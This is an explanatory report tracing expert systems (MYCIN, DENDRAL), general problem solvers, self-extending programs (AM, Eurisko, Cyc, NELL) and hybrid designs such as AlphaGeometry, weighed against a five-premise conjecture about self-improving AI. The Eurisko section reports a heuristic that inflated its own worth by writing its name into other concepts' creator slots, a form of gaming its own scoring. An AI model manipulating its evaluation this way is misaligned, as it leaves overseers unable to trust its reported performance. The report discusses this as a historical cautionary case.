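# Whether expert systems and general-purpose AI could merge into machines that model themselves and improve their own knowledge

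## Expert systems, general-purpose programs and the argument for joining them

An expert system is a program that gives advice in one narrow field, such as the treatment of infections, by applying rules that people have written. A general-purpose program is one that people can use for many unrelated tasks without rebuilding it each time. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have worked on both kinds since the 1960s, mostly in separate projects, and some have suggested that the two could merge. In the most ambitious version of this idea, the merged system would have models of its surroundings and of itself, and would use both to correct and extend its own knowledge.

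A specialist is any system that people build or train for a single domain. Expert systems are specialists, and so is a program that learned chess from recorded games, though nobody wrote its rules. A generalist is one system meant to handle many unrelated tasks.

### MYCIN

The usual example of an expert system is MYCIN, which physicians and computer scientists at Stanford University began developing in 1972 to advise doctors on antibiotics for patients with bacterial infections. Few programs of the period were as well documented. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) collected the project's experiments in a 754-page book, *Rule-Based Expert Systems*.

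The book's opening chapter, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, divides such a program into two main parts. The knowledge base holds facts and rules about the subject, and a separate inference engine applies them. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives several of the rules in English. Rule 37 is roughly that if an organism's identity is not yet certain, and it is rod-shaped, grows in the presence of oxygen and is gram-negative in a standard staining test, there is strongly suggestive evidence that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

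The engine mostly runs these rules backward, a procedure called backward chaining. It starts from a goal, such as the class of the organism, and finds the rules whose conclusions bear on it. The conditions of those rules then become goals themselves. Rule 37 requires the organism's shape, which a laboratory can report, so the program asks the physician for it. For other conditions, the engine turns to further rules. A consultation took around 50 or 60 questions, and at any of them the physician could type WHY to see the rule that had prompted the question. A second WHY displayed the next rule in the chain. To do this, the program needed only a running list of the rules in use.

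The engine contained no medical knowledge, so the Stanford group could remove the medical rules and reuse the framework, under the name EMYCIN, to build advisers for other branches of medicine and for engineering. The reasoning procedure was therefore already general in a limited sense, but people had to write a new knowledge base for each field.

### How MYCIN combines uncertain evidence

Rules in medicine are seldom certain, and the physicians on the project hedged theirs with words like "suggests". The team turned these hedges into certainty factors, numbers that run from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Rule 37 has a factor of 0.8. When a rule applies, the program multiplies the rule's factor by the certainty of its weakest condition. Suppose that every condition of Rule 37 holds for certain except the rod shape, which the laboratory puts at 0.5. The rule then lends its conclusion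 a certainty of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Suppose also that another rule, working from different evidence, supports the same conclusion at 0.5. The book's chapter *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives the formula for combining two positive factors X and Y:

combined certainty = X + Y(1 − X)

The result is 0.4 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.7. A factor of 0.5 closes half of the gap between 0.4 and full certainty, and applying the two rules in either order gives the same result.

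Conflicting evidence was harder to handle. Early versions of the program added up belief and disbelief separately, then subtracted disbelief from belief. Eight or nine favourable rules might bring belief to 0.999, but a single contrary rule at 0.8 would then reduce the result to 0.199, and MYCIN treats a statement below 0.2 as unknown. Bill van Melle, a member of the project, replaced the subtraction with (X + Y) / (1 − min(|X|, |Y|)), where X and Y are factors of opposite sign. With this formula, the same evidence gives a result above 0.99.

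The scheme's makers acknowledged other faults. Enough weak evidence will push the score of any hypothesis close to 1. A factor also combines the likelihood of an organism with the danger of leaving it untreated. For example, the rules favour *Pseudomonas* in burned patients partly because it often kills and resists most common antibiotics. But the exact numbers mattered less than one might expect. In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every rule's factor to a coarser scale. With steps of 0.2, the recommended treatment changed in none of them. With only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. The treatment was stable partly because one drug often covers many organisms, so the result may not hold in other fields.

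MYCIN's 0.2 cut-off led to an argument that matters for any plan for a machine that edits its own rules. Two rules with factors of 0.1 combine to 0.19, which is below the cut-off, so MYCIN disregards the conclusion. Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules in 1976, used factors as small as 0.05 and counted on them to add up. Clancey objected that a rule should make sense on its own. Jan Aikins, another member of the group, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without hurting the performance of Yu's system. The designers had wanted rules that a person could change one at a time, but small factors made the rules depend on each other in ways that a person couldn't see by reading a single rule.

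### Brittleness and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Engineers call a program brittle when it does well on the cases its builders foresaw but fails abruptly, often without warning, on others. The book's final chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*, gives an example. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, mischievously told MYCIN that a culture came from the amniotic fluid of a male patient, and the program accepted the entry. Its makers had given it a rule that male patients are not pregnant, to spare users some foolish questions. But evidently no rule connected that fact to the places from which a doctor can take a culture, a connection a medical student would have made unprompted.

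This narrowness was partly deliberate. The makers advised using the framework for problems in what they called a closed world, where a program picks its answers from a fixed list (MYCIN's had 120 organisms) and a bounded vocabulary can describe every case. MYCIN's decisions did very well in formal evaluations within that world, but the group never tested the program on hospital wards as planned, and it retired the knowledge base in 1978.

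Definitions, statistical correlations and causal laws all had the same if-then form in MYCIN's rules, and the program could not generally tell them apart. A rule that led straight from A to B might also leave out two intermediate steps that the expert knew but nobody recorded. This hardly mattered for diagnosis, but it became a problem when the group built GUIDON, a program for teaching students from MYCIN's rules. They had assumed that knowledge good enough for solving problems would be good enough for teaching, but students needed the missing steps. A program would also need those steps to notice when one of its rules no longer applies.

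Builders of expert systems also had to get the rules from human experts, a step that *Major Lessons from This Work* calls "the critical bottleneck in building expert systems". Usually a knowledge engineer, a programmer who worked alongside the expert, turned the expert's explanations into rules, ran the program on real cases, and revised the rules when the expert objected to the results. This was slow, and experts in harder fields seemed to have less time for it. Experts also disagreed with one another, sometimes to the point of using different concepts, and the best remedy the group found was to put one person in charge of keeping the knowledge base consistent.

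The group looked for ways around the bottleneck. Attempts to let experts talk directly to the program, without an engineer, mostly failed. The group considered having a program read simplified journal articles but concluded that simplifying the articles would take as much thought as writing the rules. Learning from cases ran into the problem of credit assignment, which is the difficulty of telling which rule caused the error when a chain of rules ends in a wrong answer.

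Edward Feigenbaum, who helped start the Stanford work, later compared the expert-system method with modern machine learning. In the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), the transcript of a meeting of expert-system pioneers, he recalls that his group wanted a "gold bar" of ready-assembled expertise from each doctor, whereas learning systems gather "gold dust" by extracting regularities from perhaps 100,000 labelled examples. For a program on lung disease, his group had about 400 rules and some 215 cases. Peter Friedland, another participant, pointed out that so few cases would have been useless with labels alone, and were valuable because a doctor had explained each diagnosis. Reid Smith added that his own projects had never had as many labelled examples as modern methods require. Hand-written rules made sense when explanations were easier to get than data.

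### From the General Problem Solver to Minsky's complaint

General-purpose programs are older than expert systems. By 1956 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon had a program that proved theorems in elementary logic. They followed it with the General Problem Solver, which they meant to work on any problem stated in the right form. Its main method, means-ends analysis, is to compare the present situation with the goal, pick out a difference, and look for an action that reduces differences of that sort. If something blocks the action, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for instance, the largest disc is on the wrong peg but can't be moved because smaller discs lie on top of it, so clearing them becomes the new goal.

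The method was general, but a person still had to describe each problem's objects, actions and differences to the program. Problems of realistic size also had too many possible sequences of actions to search. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* credits DENDRAL, a program from the mid-1960s that worked out the structure of organic molecules, as the first AI program to stress specialised knowledge over general problem-solving methods. DENDRAL led to MYCIN and to a broader belief that knowledge matters more than method. Feigenbaum and Douglas Lenat later named this belief the knowledge principle, and Lenat's Cyc project pursued it by writing down common sense by hand.

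The result was a growing collection of separate programs. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, observed in 1990 that programs for chess, geometry and kidney disease could not do each other's work and that nobody knew how to put them together. He also thought experts were easier to imitate than children. MYCIN makes this claim plausible. A few hundred rules could hold a useful part of what a specialist knows about infections, but the knowledge needed to catch the error about the male patient is the kind that people pick up without study and never think to write down.

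In *Future of AI Technology*, Minsky (1992) argued that expert systems could not communicate because they lacked everyday knowledge. A child knows that you can pull something with a string but not push it, and that you can tie up a package with string but not eat it. No computer of the time had this knowledge about the word "string", and Minsky thought the same was true of ten thousand other common words. Expert systems would first need a shared stock of everyday knowledge, including what things are for and some human psychology, so that a machine could tell which solutions people would accept.

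Minsky also disagreed with colleagues who argued over whether logic, neural networks or networks of linked concepts was the single best way to represent knowledge. He wanted one system to have several representations, with the choice depending on the problem. As a rough guide, he considered how many causes a problem has and how large an effect each one has. Statistics and neural networks suit problems with many causes that each have a small effect, while logic suits problems with a few causes that have large effects. Problems with many causes that all have large effects tend to be intractable, though analogy with earlier cases may still help.

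Minsky had some experience of trying this. In *Smart Machines*, Minsky (1996) describes a 1960s project to build a robot with a camera and a mechanical hand. One researcher tried to recognise objects by their edges and another by their surfaces, but neither method was dependable. Using several methods made the robot more robust, though Minsky admits that neither it nor its descendants became really reliable. He blamed programmers' habit of perfecting one method, whereas a person would keep several and switch when one failed. He recalls that some people had proposed combining the separate AI programs into one, but none of them had a good idea of how to do it. So in the mid-1990s the proposal had a partial experiment behind it but no working design.

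### Language models

Since then, language models have emerged as a different kind of general-purpose program. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out more or less random. A training program feeds the network a passage of text, has it assign a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word, and compares the prediction with what follows. It then adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. After training on trillions of fragments, the weights hold a great deal of grammar, fact and everyday knowledge, because all of these help to predict text.

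Developers usually train the model further on examples of instructions followed well. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. In mathematics and programming, a program can often do the scoring by checking the final answer or running the code.

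Many systems also give the model tools, such as web search, a calculator or a specialist program. The model writes a command in an agreed format, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model is working from. Software that repeats this cycle toward a goal turns the model into an agent.

A present-day language model can answer Minsky's questions about string, discuss a chess position and explain a kidney disease, so his 1992 complaint is out of date in that respect. But language models lack some of what made MYCIN attractive. An editor could open MYCIN's knowledge base, find Rule 37 and change it. No single weight in a language model corresponds to a rule like that, and changing the weights to correct one fact can disturb others. In ordinary use the weights are frozen, so anything the model is to retain from one task to the next has to go into external memory,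 meaning notes, rules or code stored outside the weights. The old proposal to join the two kinds of system has come back largely because language models have broad knowledge that is hard to inspect, while expert systems have narrow knowledge that people can inspect and correct.

### The conjecture in five premises

The conjecture usually appears more as a hope than as an argument. The reconstruction below sets out what would have to be true for it to be correct.

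1. Engineers can join specialists and a generalist so that the whole does what neither part can do alone. (Such a whole is a hybrid system.)
2. The whole will have a world model, an internal structure that predicts what the surroundings will do given an action, and this model will hold in new situations.
3. The whole will have a usable self-model, an internal structure with which it can answer questions about itself.
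4. It can use both models to revise its knowledge, and the revisions will mostly be corrections.
5. The improvements will build on one another.

McCarthy's amniotic-fluid trick illustrates what each premise requires. Suppose an engineer connects MYCIN to a language model. The first premise requires the combined system to catch the impossible entry and still prescribe as well as MYCIN did. The second requires it to foresee the effects of its advice in patients unlike those in any earlier case. The third requires it to detect that its rules on pregnancy and its rules on cultures are not connected, and to report the gap accurately. The fourth requires it to write the missing rule without upsetting the balance among the other 500, which Aikins doubted even a doctor could do. The fifth requires the repaired rules to make the next gap easier to find or fix. Otherwise the system collects useful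 patches at a steady or falling rate, as any well-maintained program does.

The premises need separate tests because a system can meet some and fail others. A hybrid may work very well without a self-model, since its designers can decide in advance when each part should run. An accurate self-model also does not guarantee good revisions, because a program may identify exactly which rule it used but have no way to check whether the rule is true. It needs a verifier, which is anything that checks a proposed answer or change, such as a proof checker, a test suite or a measurement. The physicians on the MYCIN project served as its verifiers.

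Several early programs tried to do without those physicians, so the history in *Early programs built to extend their own knowledge* bears on the fourth and fifth premises. The report examines the first premise in *How a specialist and a generalist can be joined* and *Whether general models absorb specialists or keep calling on them*, the second in *What a world model is and how one is learned* and *Whether general-purpose models contain world models*, and the third in *What a self-model is and how complete one can be* and *How well language models know themselves*. It examines the fourth in *How a system can reason about its own reasoning* and *How a machine revises what it knows*, and the fifth in *Whether a system's improvements to itself can build on one another*. *What the evidence supports* assesses all five together.

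## Early programs built to extend their own knowledge

From the mid-1970s, some researchers tried to build programs that would correct and extend their own knowledge with less help than MYCIN needed from physicians. Four of these programs are early tests of the fourth and fifth premises, that a system can improve its own knowledge and that its improvements will build on one another. Douglas Lenat led the work on AM, Eurisko and Cyc. A group at Carnegie Mellon University built NELL, which read the web for much of the 2010s.

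### AM

Lenat wrote AM at Stanford for his doctorate, which he completed in 1976. AM defined new mathematical concepts, collected examples of them and proposed conjectures, as Lenat (1979) describes in *AM article for AI Handbook*. It did not prove anything, whereas most mathematical programs of the period tried to prove theorems that people gave them.

AM stored each concept as a frame, a data structure with named slots. The 25 kinds of slot held such things as definitions, examples, generalisations, conjectures and a number for the concept's worth. The frame AM built for prime numbers listed 2, 3, 5 and 7 among its examples and had a worth of 800. Lenat started the program with 115 concepts, mostly about sets and none about numbers, and left most of their slots empty.

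All of AM's work consisted of filling slots. It kept a list of possible tasks, called the agenda, which sometimes held hundreds of entries, such as finding examples of primes. Each task had a score based on the combined reasons for doing it. AM took the highest-scoring task, ran whichever of its roughly 250 heuristics applied, and returned to the agenda. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that often helps but isn't guaranteed to. One of AM's was that if a concept has very few examples, a looser version of it might be more interesting. Running a heuristic could fill a slot, create a new concept or add a task to the agenda.

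In one run, after defining the divisors of a number, AM followed a heuristic for examining extreme cases and looked for numbers with very few divisors. It found 24 numbers with exactly two divisors and 11 with exactly three, and all 11 were perfect squares. This coincidence led AM to examine their square roots, each of which had exactly two divisors. (The divisors of 169 are 1, 13 and 169, and those of its root, 13, are 1 and 13.) AM raised the scores of the concepts involved. The person watching then typed in the name "Primes" for the numbers with two divisors.

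In a couple of hours AM defined about 300 concepts, half of them well known to mathematicians. It found the natural numbers, then addition, then multiplication in four different ways. It conjectured that every number has a unique set of prime factors, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. The scores on the agenda evidently helped AM choose useful tasks. When Lenat made it alternate its highest-scoring task with a random one, it took twice as long, about what one would expect if the random tasks contributed nothing.

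*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a journalist's account that draws on interviews with Lenat, reports that after some 200 discoveries, AM's share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to below 10%. AM began defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat's explanation was that he had written the heuristics for sets, and they gave poor guidance about numbers. AM could create concepts but not heuristics, so its heuristics became less useful as it moved further from its starting point. Adding a few by hand raised the success rate only slightly. Lenat also noted that a person could teach AM a concept properly in a couple of hours, which was almost always a better use of time than waiting for the program to find and master it. The fifth premise therefore failed for AM, because its discoveries did not make later ones easier.

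### Eurisko

Lenat's remedy was to let the program work on its heuristics too. AM's heuristics were pieces of program code, but in Eurisko, which he had begun by 1976, each heuristic was a frame with slots, like any other concept. A heuristic about when to generalise a concept could therefore generalise another heuristic, or itself. Eurisko could also raise or lower a heuristic's worth according to its results.

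Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of one trillion credits. A fleet could have up to 100 ships, and each ship involved about fifty design decisions, so no computer could try every combination. Lenat gave Eurisko 146 concepts from the game and had it simulate about 10,000 battles between its own designs over several weeks. After each battle, it adjusted the designs and the worth it assigned to the concepts behind them. The worth of energy guns, for example, fell from 500 to 100 because cheap armour could stop them.

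Most human players built about twenty agile, lightly armoured ships with enormous guns. Eurisko designed a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small weapons. In its first battle at the 1981 national championship it lost 50 ships, but its opponent lost 19 of 20. Most later opponents surrendered within minutes, and Eurisko won the tournament. For 1982 the organisers changed the rules and released the final version only about a week before the tournament. Eurisko won again, and the organisers asked Lenat not to come back.

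Lenat credited himself with 60% of the first win and Eurisko with 40%. He left the program running overnight, and in the morning he encouraged the promising ideas and deleted mistakes. The second win is better evidence for the fifth premise. Lenat told Johnson that a week would not have been enough in the first year, but that by 1982 Eurisko had heuristics general enough to carry over to the new rules. Earlier learning had made later learning faster, at least within one game and with a person filtering the results.

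Eurisko also produced a failure that designers of learning systems still worry about. Each concept had a slot for its creator's name, which was always Lenat at first and later often a heuristic. During one run, Lenat saw the worth of a new heuristic keep rising, though it did nothing useful. It found the concepts with the highest worth and wrote its own name into their creator slots. The heuristic had arisen by mutation, and it survived because Eurisko kept its scores in the same memory that its heuristics could edit. The Traveller designs were less vulnerable to this because a fleet also had to win battles under the game's rules.

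### Disputes over what the two programs had shown

Lenat had expected the move from concepts to heuristics to be simple, but in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), he and John Seely Brown, a researcher at Xerox, admitted that it had proved much harder. They traced the difficulty to the way the programs represented knowledge. AM's concepts were short definitions in Lisp, a programming language that makes it easy for one program to take another apart and alter it. Suppose a definition counts two lists as equal if both are empty, or if their first items match and the remaining lists are equal. If a program deletes the requirement that the first items match, the definition fits any two lists of the same length. This turns equality into a crude notion of number, and AM got from sets to numbers by a step of this kind.

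Elementary mathematics and Lisp fit together so well that a small edit to a useful definition often gives another useful definition. But a small edit to the Lisp code of a good heuristic nearly always gave a worthless one, so Lenat had to devise a new language for Eurisko that broke heuristics into many small slots. On this account, AM's success owed a good deal to how well its notation suited its subject, and one should not expect the same method to work in every subject.

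Other researchers had trouble checking any of this. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as an example of their field's bad habit of building impressive programs without stating clearly how they worked, so that nobody could build on them. The criticism bears on Lenat's main claim that a few hundred general heuristics are enough to guide mathematical discovery. His thesis gave the heuristics in English, where a phrase like "not very often" might stand for code that contained a good deal of mathematical judgement. If so, some of AM's ability came from code that readers never saw.

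Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called Lenat's AM a success for its behaviour but a methodological failure, because no follow-up studies had examined what caused its successes and failures. Haase, at MIT, observed in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that no generation of automated mathematicians had followed AM. He credited Lenat with returning to his program's problems, since most projects in the field ended after a handful of examples.

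### Cyc and the knowledge principle

Lenat blamed AM's decline on its fixed heuristics in 1979 and on representation in 1984. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) then concluded in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* that AM and Eurisko had failed because they knew too little at the start. A program learns new things by relating them to what it already knows, so one that starts with very little will learn slowly. This third explanation is plausible, but no experiment had distinguished among the three.

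The paper builds on the knowledge principle and stresses knowledge specific to the task. Its best example is DENDRAL, the chemistry program. For a compound of 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom, geometry alone allows 42,867,912 structures. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut this to about 14.7 million, and knowledge of mass spectrometry and general chemistry cut it to about 1.1 million. After the chemists added rules for interpreting one more kind of measurement, only one structure was left, so a better search method would not have helped.

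Lenat and Feigenbaum then added the breadth hypothesis. They argued that in situations its builders did not foresee, a program has to fall back on increasingly general knowledge or find an analogy in a distant field. They applied the same argument to connecting expert systems. For example, a program that schedules factory machines might record only each machine's location. If someone drills a hole through a machine's base plate, a person can see that the machine is still fit for large parts but not for small ones that might fall through. The program cannot infer this from locations, and a second program with different shortcuts cannot help it. Like Minsky in 1992, Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that connecting such systems would require everyday knowledge, and they thought it would take nearly all the knowledge that people assume others have.

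Lenat had begun to build that stock in 1984, when he started Cyc at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. His team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence and wrote down what a reader must already know to understand each one. An article might mention, for example, that Wellington was saddened by Napoleon's death. To conclude that Wellington outlived Napoleon, a program needs the facts that people must be alive to be sad and that they live only once.

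Cyc was to grow in three stages. People would first enter knowledge by hand, at a roughly constant rate. The program would learn more slowly than this at first, but it would speed up as its knowledge base grew, until it could learn faster by reading than people could enter knowledge by hand. Once it had read everything that people know, it would have to make discoveries of its own to keep learning. Under a million frames were expected to be enough for a significant gain in performance, and building them would take about two person-centuries of work, $50 million and a decade. One estimate behind the frame count was Minsky's, that a person stores about four lasting memories an hour until adulthood, or 800,000 over 200,000 hours.

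They called the evidence for the knowledge principle overwhelming and the evidence for the breadth hypothesis strong, but claimed only a moderate basis for the three stages. Although they were the plan's most committed advocates, they treated the fifth premise as an open question. They said nobody would know whether the rate of discovery would rise or fall beyond the limits of human knowledge until a program got there.

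Some early evidence suggested that existing knowledge speeds up the entry of more. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) proposed that the team could add a new item by copying and editing a similar one, with the program suggesting what to copy. In a talk from about the same time, *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, Lenat reported that the team took four hours to lay out the concepts of the medical professions but only nine minutes for education, because they could change patients to students and adapt the other concepts in the same way. But people did this work, and they had chosen two very similar fields.

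### Smith's reply, and what became of Cyc

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, replied to Lenat and Feigenbaum in *The owl and the electric encyclopedia* (1991). He objected that they had gone straight from broad intuitions about knowledge to a plan for typing it in, without the theory needed in between, especially an account of what gives the entries their meaning. For Smith, meaning depends on use by someone taking part in the world. A person who reads in an encyclopedia that rain makes roads slippery can see that it is raining and drive more slowly, but adding entries to the encyclopedia does not enable it to do either.

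Lenat and Feigenbaum had partly anticipated this objection. They granted that Cyc would not see or move, but argued that it needed only enough knowledge of seeing and moving to understand people who do. That may be enough for answering questions about people, but the argument is less convincing for a system that is supposed to correct itself. Cyc can use logic to detect that two of its entries conflict, but logic alone will not show which entry is false.

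Eleven years into the project, Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported that a person-century of work had produced about a million hand-written axioms. To keep so many rules in order, the team gave up numerical certainty factors, which had made MYCIN's meningitis rules depend on one another. Instead, Cyc treated most rules as true by default and weighed the arguments for and against a conclusion. The team also tied each rule to a context, so that "you can see other people's noses" doesn't conflict with "you can't see anything in total darkness." One prototype searched personnel records for violations of common sense, such as employees hired before they were born. This sort of check would have caught McCarthy's male patient with amniotic fluid.

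Cyc was not yet learning much on its own. The plan had been for reading and machine learning to take over from human teaching in the mid-1990s, and in 1995 Lenat wrote that the project was moving toward that point. By the early 2020s Cyc held some 30 million assertions, after about 2,000 person-years of work, ten times the 1987 estimate. Companies used it, mostly to combine and query data, but no public test had shown it learning faster than people could teach it.

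Language models picked up much of the same everyday knowledge by predicting text. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum included "If only our neural net were big enough" in a list of the field's idle wishes. In 1995 Lenat denied that statistics about words could settle whether the pen in a sentence is a writing instrument or an enclosure. Large networks trained on text now settle such cases routinely. This counts heavily against the claim that people had to write the first million entries by hand, but much less against the breadth hypothesis, because language models seem to be flexible because of the range of what they have learned. Lenat himself came to favor combining the approaches, and in 2023, the year he died, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed joining Cyc to language models, a design discussed in *How a specialist and a generalist can be joined*.

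### NELL

Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon started NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, in January 2010. It began with far less than Cyc. It had about 120 categories, such as cities and baked goods, and 55 relations, such as which athlete plays for which team, with 10 to 15 examples of each. It was built to find more examples on the web every day and to get better at finding them. From the cities it already had, it could learn that the words "mayor of" often come before a city's name, and then use those words to find more cities.

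A program that learns from its own output in this way tends to drift. One false city can lead to a misleading phrase, which brings in more false cities. The group tried to prevent this with coupled learning, which means training many classifiers at once and using each to restrain the others. Anything NELL had accepted as a city could not also be a baked good. If it read that someone was the mayor of somewhere, the first name had to belong to a person and the second to a place. NELL also had several methods of reading, which separately used phrases in sentences, lists and tables on web pages, and features of the word itself, such as capital letters and endings. It was more likely to accept a candidate that several methods supported.

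Coupling slowed the drift but did not stop it. According to the group's first report, NELL had collected about 242,000 beliefs after 67 days, and the researchers estimated that 74% of them were true. The estimate was about 90% for beliefs from the first third of the run, 71% for the middle third, and 57% for the last third. Some decline is natural, since easy facts come first, but NELL also trained on its mistakes. At one point it classified internet cookies as baked goods. Because it had read about people deleting internet cookies, it classified files as baked goods too when it read about people deleting them. The constraints could catch an error only when two parts of the system produced conflicting results, and evidently no other part contradicted the first mistake.

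For about six months NELL ran with very little help. It did well on roughly three-quarters of its categories and relations and much worse on the rest. In June 2010 the researchers began spending about five minutes every two weeks on each category and relation, correcting blatant errors. This took far less labour than Cyc had, and it was effective because correcting one early mistake could prevent many later ones. By 2018 NELL had about 120 million beliefs, with widely varying confidence, and still had help from people.

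### What the four programs had in common

All four programs judged new knowledge mostly by what they already had. AM scored its concepts with heuristics it could not change, while Eurisko's heuristics could change its scores. Cyc could compare an entry with its other entries, and NELL's classifiers had learned from its earlier beliefs. Such checks find contradictions but miss errors that are consistent with everything else. People had to find and remove those errors, such as Eurisko's bad heuristics and the computer files that NELL had classified as baked goods. The main exception was Eurisko's work on the game Traveller, where simulated battles served as a verifier. In that work, Eurisko came closer than any of the other programs to satisfying both premises. Many current self-modifying programs, which *Whether a system's improvements to itself can build on one another* examines, depend on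 a similar test or score.

The programs fell short in different ways, which affects how much each one counts against the conjecture. AM shows that a system with fixed methods can reach the limit of what those methods can discover. Eurisko could change its methods, but most of the evidence about it comes from its maker, who was also editing it. Cyc is weak evidence against the fifth premise, because the stage at which learning was supposed to accelerate never properly began. NELL is the most troubling case for the conjecture, because its knowledge did build on itself. Each phrase it learned brought in new facts, and each fact could lead to new phrases, but errors spread the same way.

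## How a specialist and a generalist can be joined

NELL had no outside check to correct its mistake of classifying computer files as baked goods. A specialist can provide such a check for a generalist, which can in turn help the specialist with questions its builders did not foresee. The conjecture's first premise is that engineers can get both benefits in one system. Designs differ in which part makes the final decision and in whether the two work together on each task or interact only during training.

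### Minsky's case for mixed designs

In 1991, when many people saw rule-based programs and neural networks as rivals, Minsky argued for using several representations. He said that neural networks, unlike rule-based programs, could not search through alternatives or keep track of subgoals, because they lacked the short-term memory needed to put one part of a problem aside while working on another.

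He thought people use several representations at once. In his example, someone who hears "Mary gave Jack the book" forms a picture of the scene, a sense of the movement, and assumptions about what Mary and Jack want. If one of these doesn't help, another still may.

The system then needs a component to manage its representations. This manager can't just reuse whatever worked on the most similar earlier problem, because what counts as similar depends on the goal. Two armchairs of the same shape are alike if you want to sit down, but not if you have to carry one upstairs and it is much heavier. Minsky suspected that the human mind relies partly on a kind of censor with a massive record of past failures. His guess was about people, but it suggests that a mixed system needs some information about its own weaknesses.

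### Forms of joining

The simplest way to join the two is tool calling, in which a generalist calls on a specialist as a language model calls on a calculator. In his 2019 talk *The Promise and Limitations of AI*, Lenat gives the example of Cyc passing a picture to an image-recognition program, which returns a statement in Cyc's notation that the picture shows a cat. The specialist needs no information about the wider task, but someone has to put the question in a form it accepts. In *Evaluating revolutions in artificial intelligence from a human perspective*, Kenneth Forbus of Northwestern University observes that the most impressive reasoning programs start work only after someone has done this. Engineers at Amazon, for example, use one to find software bugs that appear only after a sequence of more than 30 events, but they first have to describe the software in a formal logic.

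In a propose-and-check design, the generalist suggests an answer, the specialist tests it, and the generalist tries again if the test fails. The system accepts only answers that pass, so a bad suggestion delays the result but does not become the final answer. Tool calling gives no such protection, because the generalist can misread or ignore a correct reply from the specialist.

A third arrangement is a shared workspace that many specialists read and add to. Cyc works this way internally. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, report that it had more than 1,100 reasoning modules. One balances chemical equations, and another answers questions like whether Austin is in the Milky Way by looking up a stored list of what lies inside what. At each step, the most efficient module that can make progress does so, and then all the modules can try the updated problem.

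Engineers can also train a generalist on a specialist's output. In the 2019 talk, Lenat suggested that Cyc could derive trillions of simple consequences from its entries and phrase each in many ways as training text. The generalist can then work without the specialist, but it only approximates what the specialist does and lacks the specialist's guarantees.

### AlphaGeometry

AlphaGeometry, a program from Google DeepMind, uses both a propose-and-check loop and training on a specialist's output. It proves plane geometry theorems of the kind set at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. It has two parts, a symbolic engine and a language model (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*).

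Like MYCIN, the engine has if-then rules, but its rules hold without exception and it runs them forward. It starts from a problem's premises and adds every conclusion that follows, until it reaches the goal or runs out of new conclusions. A companion routine does the algebra of angles, ratios and lengths.

Suppose the problem is to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C.

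1. The engine deduces what it can from the premises and gets stuck before it reaches the goal.
2. The language model reads the problem and adds one construction: let D be the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine resumes. It now has BD = DC, so the triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, and their angles at B and C must be equal.

Harder problems need more rounds. The proof for one 2015 problem uses three added points. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the engine needs help because symbolic deduction cannot introduce new objects. A person could program it to add points, but there are infinitely many to choose from. The language model narrows the choice, and the full system keeps up to 512 of its suggestions under consideration. The engine still makes every deduction, so a poor suggestion cannot lead to a false proof.

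The model learned to make these suggestions from the engine's proofs. The team generated nearly a billion random sets of premises, ran the engine on them, and traced each conclusion back to the premises it depended on. When a proof relied on a point that the conclusion did not mention, the team's program moved the construction of that point from the premises into the proof, so that the model would learn to add such points itself. This produced 100 million computer-generated proofs, about 9 million of them with added points.

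Trinh and colleagues compared several methods on 30 IMO problems:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Wu's method, which uses algebra | 10 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with hand-written rules for constructions | 18 |
| Engine with the trained language model (AlphaGeometry) | 25 |

AlphaGeometry's trained model raised the engine's score from 14 to 25, but GPT-4, the only generalist in the comparison, raised it by just one. The trained model learned only from machine-made geometry proofs, so it is a specialist too. The result is good evidence that a learned part and a rule-based part can do together what neither can do alone. We can conclude much less from it about generalists, at least those of 2024. The advantage over hand-written rules was also smaller on an easier set of 231 problems, where AlphaGeometry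 solved 98.7% and the engine with hand-written rules solved 92.2%.

*Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) showed that some of the benefit does not require a language model. Wu's method turns a diagram into polynomial equations. A symbolic system that combined it with other methods came within four problems of AlphaGeometry's score, and AlphaGeometry and Wu's method together solved 27 of the 30 problems. This supports Minsky's argument, because methods that fail on different problems can solve more together than either can alone, whether or not one of them is learned.

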